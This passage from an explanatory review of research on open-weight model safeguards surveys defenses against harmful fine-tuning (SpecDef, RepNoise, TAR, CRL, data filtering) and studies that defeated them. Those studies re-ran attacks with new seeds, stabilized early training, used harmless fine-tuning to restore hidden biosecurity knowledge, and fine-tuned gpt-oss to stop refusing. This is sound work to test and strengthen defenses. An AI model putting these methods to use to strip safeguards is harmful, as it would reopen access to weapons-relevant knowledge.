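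Rosati and colleagues considered three ways to impede harmful fine-tuning. A defender could put the model in a bad local minimum, a dip in the loss landscape meant to trap training. This resembles the picture in "Self-Destructing Models", but Rosati and colleagues cite evidence that such dips are rare in deep networks, extremely hard to find and possible to escape with added randomness. A defender could also move the weights far from any good solution to the harmful task, but a pretrained model usually starts close to one. The remaining option is to change the curvature, which measures how sharply the slope of the loss changes as the weights move.

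High curvature slows training because it forces the attacker to take small steps. Training is then like descending a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Steps that are too long bounce between the sides and climb out, while steps short enough to be safe make little progress along the floor. In a simple valley whose sides curve 10 times as sharply as its floor, halving the distance to the lowest point takes about 7 safe steps. If the sides curve 10,000 times as sharply, it takes about 6,900.

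Rosati and colleagues proved that a defender can raise a network's curvature by increasing the largest singular values of its weight matrices, and they built a method called SpecDef that does this. SpecDef multiplies part of a layer's output by a large number, and an added layer divides it by the same number. The model's answers stay the same, but they become far more sensitive to small changes in the added layer. In tests on a Llama-3.1-8B model that had unlearned biosecurity knowledge, ordinary fine-tuning restored the knowledge within about 120 steps. When SpecDef used a multiplier of 10,000, every attempt broke the model before restoring the knowledge.

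SpecDef blocks harmless training as effectively as harmful training, so it does not achieve task blocking. It removes the advantage of starting from a pretrained model for every user, which removes much of the reason to release the weights. The authors suggest that future versions might restrict the effect to particular kinds of data.

Their other main theorem concerns an attacker who understands the defense. Such an attacker can spread the enlarged effect over additional layers, which makes it much weaker in each. If the largest multiplying effect in any layer is M, a model about *k* times as large can reduce it to

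$$M^{1/k}$$

The multiplier's effect falls from 1,000,000 to 1,000 in a model twice as large, and to 100 in one three times as large. The defender can choose a larger multiplier, but the computation the attacker needs grows only with its logarithm. On a model with 360 million parameters, undoing a multiplier of 100,000 required about four times as many parameters as the protected model had, and undoing one of 10 million required about ten times as many. Training steps on the enlarged model took an average of 7.5 seconds, up from 2.7.

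The proof covers defenses that slow training by changing the size of these effects in the weight matrices. Rosati and colleagues extend the conclusion to any defense that works by maximizing the attacker's training time. That extension depends on their argument against local minima and distant weights, which rests largely on earlier studies. The conclusion does not rule out defenses that work in other ways, such as keeping the knowledge out of the weights entirely.

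Defenses that succeed in slowing training give discouraging results by the 2023 standard, which was the resources needed to train from random weights. An informed attacker has to train a model several times larger, with steps that take a few times longer, but this still takes far fewer resources than pretraining a large language model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that this kind of protection can prevent accidental loss of safeguards and deter attackers with little skill or money, but not a state trying to develop weapons.

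## What later tests found, and the turn to filtering training data

The teams that developed RepNoise and TAR reported that, in their own tests, both methods resisted most fine-tuning attacks. Qi, Henderson and colleagues re-examined those results in a December 2024 paper that later appeared at ICLR 2025. They attacked the defended models the two teams had released, using only the kinds of attack each team had studied. Small changes to the tests still defeated both defenses.

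### Repeating the original attacks

The smallest change was to run the same attack more than once. Fine-tuning results normally vary from run to run because the training program shuffles the examples. The RepNoise team's code had switched shuffling off, so an attack gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues switched it on, kept everything else the same, and ran each attack five times with different random seeds. RepNoise's published results fell within the range of these runs. But for the two stronger attacks, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7b-chat after the same attack.

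They repeated three attacks on TAR in the same way. The TAR team had reported that two of them failed completely and the third raised biosecurity accuracy on WMDP to about 45%. Over five runs, each attack reached more than 60% at least once, close to the undefended model's score. These attacks lasted 1,000 steps, so they don't contradict the narrower claim the TAR team made two months later, which covered 500 steps.

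Repetition matters because an attacker can test the model after each run and keep the best result. If one run succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent runs succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose a defense stops 70% of runs (an invented figure). It then stops all five runs only 17% of the time.

Averaging results over many attacks can hide the same problem. The 2024 version of the TAR paper gave its main result as an average over 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of these were variations of one attack on one dataset, and that only two of the 28 trained adapters, a method both teams had found could get past TAR. The average therefore gave little weight to the attacks that worked, although an attacker needs only one. Adding more variants that fail will also lower the average without making the defense any stronger.

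### Why the defenses failed

Qi and colleagues then examined how TAR had stopped some attacks. In the first few steps of these attacks, the gradients were extremely large and the loss shot up. The researchers suspect that the resulting weight changes were large enough to break the model before it could relearn anything. An attack designed to keep early training stable avoided the jump in loss and consistently recovered most of the biosecurity score. TAR's protection may therefore have depended largely on the attacker training the model carelessly.

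Qi and colleagues also tested whether the defenses had removed any knowledge. If a model has lost some information, training it on data without that information shouldn't bring it back. Yet fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its ability to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning the TAR model on the text that its developers had chosen to preserve its ordinary knowledge also recovered much of its biosecurity score. Both results suggest that the defenses had hidden the knowledge but left it in the weights.

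An early version of the TAR model revealed some of this knowledge without retraining. Its biosecurity accuracy was near 25% on the standard test, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the four answer letters. Accuracy was above 45% when the researchers asked the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. A model with a low WMDP score may therefore just do badly in one format.

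The TAR team then released a second version, after finding that biology text had contaminated the data meant to preserve harmless knowledge. The new version no longer did better in the chat format, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions, such as what microbiology is. Other abilities had also suffered, as these scores show:

| Test | Ordinary Llama model | TAR, second version |
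|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 32.2% |

The loss in general knowledge that the TAR team reported understates the damage, because it was measured with MMLU, which only requires a model to choose among four answers. On math and programming tests, which require writing, the TAR model often produced nonsense. It also complied with more harmful requests outside biology, possibly because the new training had weakened its earlier refusal training.

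Qi and colleagues accept that such defenses may still require more effort from attackers in some cases, and that a defense which only prevents accidental loss of safeguards would be useful. They advise stating exactly which attacks a defense should withstand, as a burglary rating does for a safe, and then testing it with attacks designed against that particular defense. They warn that after a decade of research on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), slightly modified attacks still regularly break the field's published defenses.

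### A broader comparison

Qi and colleagues studied two defenses closely. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, each with up to 8 billion parameters, using the same procedure. It used nine attacks: six kinds of harmful fine-tuning, two kinds of harmless fine-tuning and one that manipulates the model's internal representations. An automated search made 40 attempts with different settings for each pair of model and attack.

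The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complies with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers are. An attempt counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without this condition, the search could favor models that comply with everything but have lost most of their ability to help. In one case, unrestricted fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

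At least one attack on each of the 21 models produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. Five of the models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose weights the defenses' developers had released. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12 from the ordinary model's 0.88, but the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. CRL, which trains a model to separate its representations of harmful and harmless content, helped somewhat against accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning, after which average harmfulness was 0.26, compared with 0.35 without the defense. After malicious attacks, the average was 0.85 with or without CRL.

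Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses to each of three models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the seven changed average harmfulness under malicious attacks by no more than 0.04. Two others severely damaged the Llama models' general abilities and still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or more. The seventh, TAR, reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

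Some defenses did better against a shorter, weaker attack whose data was only 2% harmful. With carefully tuned settings, a defense called Booster cut harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. After the full-strength attack, harmfulness still reached at least 0.82 with every version of the two defenses tested. The partial success is therefore relevant mainly to companies that control their customers' fine-tuning.

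In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no safer. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after harmful fine-tuning, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

Casper and colleagues found a similar gap between developers' and outsiders' results across the field. Papers that propose defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps. One step can process dozens of examples, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. But TAR's developers counted in steps and still had to reduce their claim from thousands of steps to hundreds.

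Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, overcame both TAR and SEAM without fine-tuning, although TAR held up better.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If it is so hard to block access to knowledge in a model's weights, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it by filtering hazardous material out of the data before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on biology that could be relevant to weapons.

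O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering, on 550 billion tokens each. To build the filters, they had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, then searched all the training data for those terms. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept. The strictest filter discarded the rest. A milder filter also used a classifier, a small model trained to recognize hazardous biology, to keep harmless documents in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

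WMDP turned out to be a weaker test than it seems, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biosecurity questions with no knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a format in which the model judges each answer separately. Because of this shortcut, scores in the 40s in the TAR results don't prove that the knowledge has come back, but scores above 60% are too high for the shortcut alone to explain.

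The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge answers separately, and their general abilities showed no decline. They substantially resisted fine-tuning on hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the comparison defenses withstood. Those defenses were versions of circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its representations of harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR because they considered it expensive and delicate.

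Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. RepNoise and TAR had failed similar tests with harmless data. The filtered models' resistance is good evidence that they lack the knowledge and that an attacker would have to supply it.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power, since creating the WMDP questions and training texts cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. It is still unclear how much data an attacker would need. The experiment compared filtered models with an unfiltered one but not with one starting from random weights, so it doesn't show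 whether filtering meets the 2023 standard of making an attacker start from scratch.

In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues studied safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. They left safeguards that rely on the model lacking harmful knowledge for future work, so their negative results don't apply to filtering training data.

### Where filtering falls short

A model that lacks some knowledge can still use it when someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given a passage containing the answer. Many AI systems can now find such passages by searching the web. Adding circuit breaking prevented the models from using the passages, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage.

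Filtering also seems to work only for certain harms. Earlier studies had removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for scientific knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small share of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. They did not test this explanation directly.

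Their evidence comes from fairly small, text-only models that are less capable than other open models of their size. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP's biosecurity questions. The strict filter also discarded many harmless documents, which could have effects that standard tests miss. Finally, filtering requires a developer to train a new model, whereas TAR and RepNoise can be applied to a finished one.

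Partial filtering may achieve little. OpenAI halved the amount of some biology-related data used to train its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on all of that data. The two did about equally well on biology tests, so the reduction had no substantial effect. The remaining half may have taught gpt-oss many of the same facts.

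Cybersecurity is harder to filter because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, down from 90.5% for a version trained with that material but still far above the 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

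These scores measure what the model can do as released. Testing its tamper resistance would require fine-tuning it on the missing material and seeing how quickly its score recovered. K3.1 Pro also builds on K3 with further training, so filtering the new data could not remove anything K3 had already learned.

### Assuming that the safeguards will fail

Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove its safeguards, and tested how dangerous the model could then become. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero and preserved its abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

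They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored slightly higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others, and did about as well on tests by the nonprofit SecureBio. In cybersecurity it scored below o3, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The altered model was only marginally better than existing open-weight models in biology, if at all. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

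The study may have underestimated the worst case. Wallace and colleagues had limited training data for the attacks, and they note that restoring the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out might have increased the model's abilities. They also warn against judging a release only by what it adds to existing open models, because a series of small increases in ability could still add up to a dangerous level.

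Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of fine-tuning test before release. Such a test lets a developer base the release decision on the worst case rather than on safeguards that attackers can remove, but it doesn't protect the model. If the worst case is too dangerous, the developer has to withhold the weights or find a defense that works. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the "High" level, and wrote that safe releases would then need approaches like those in "Self-Destructing Models" and TAR.
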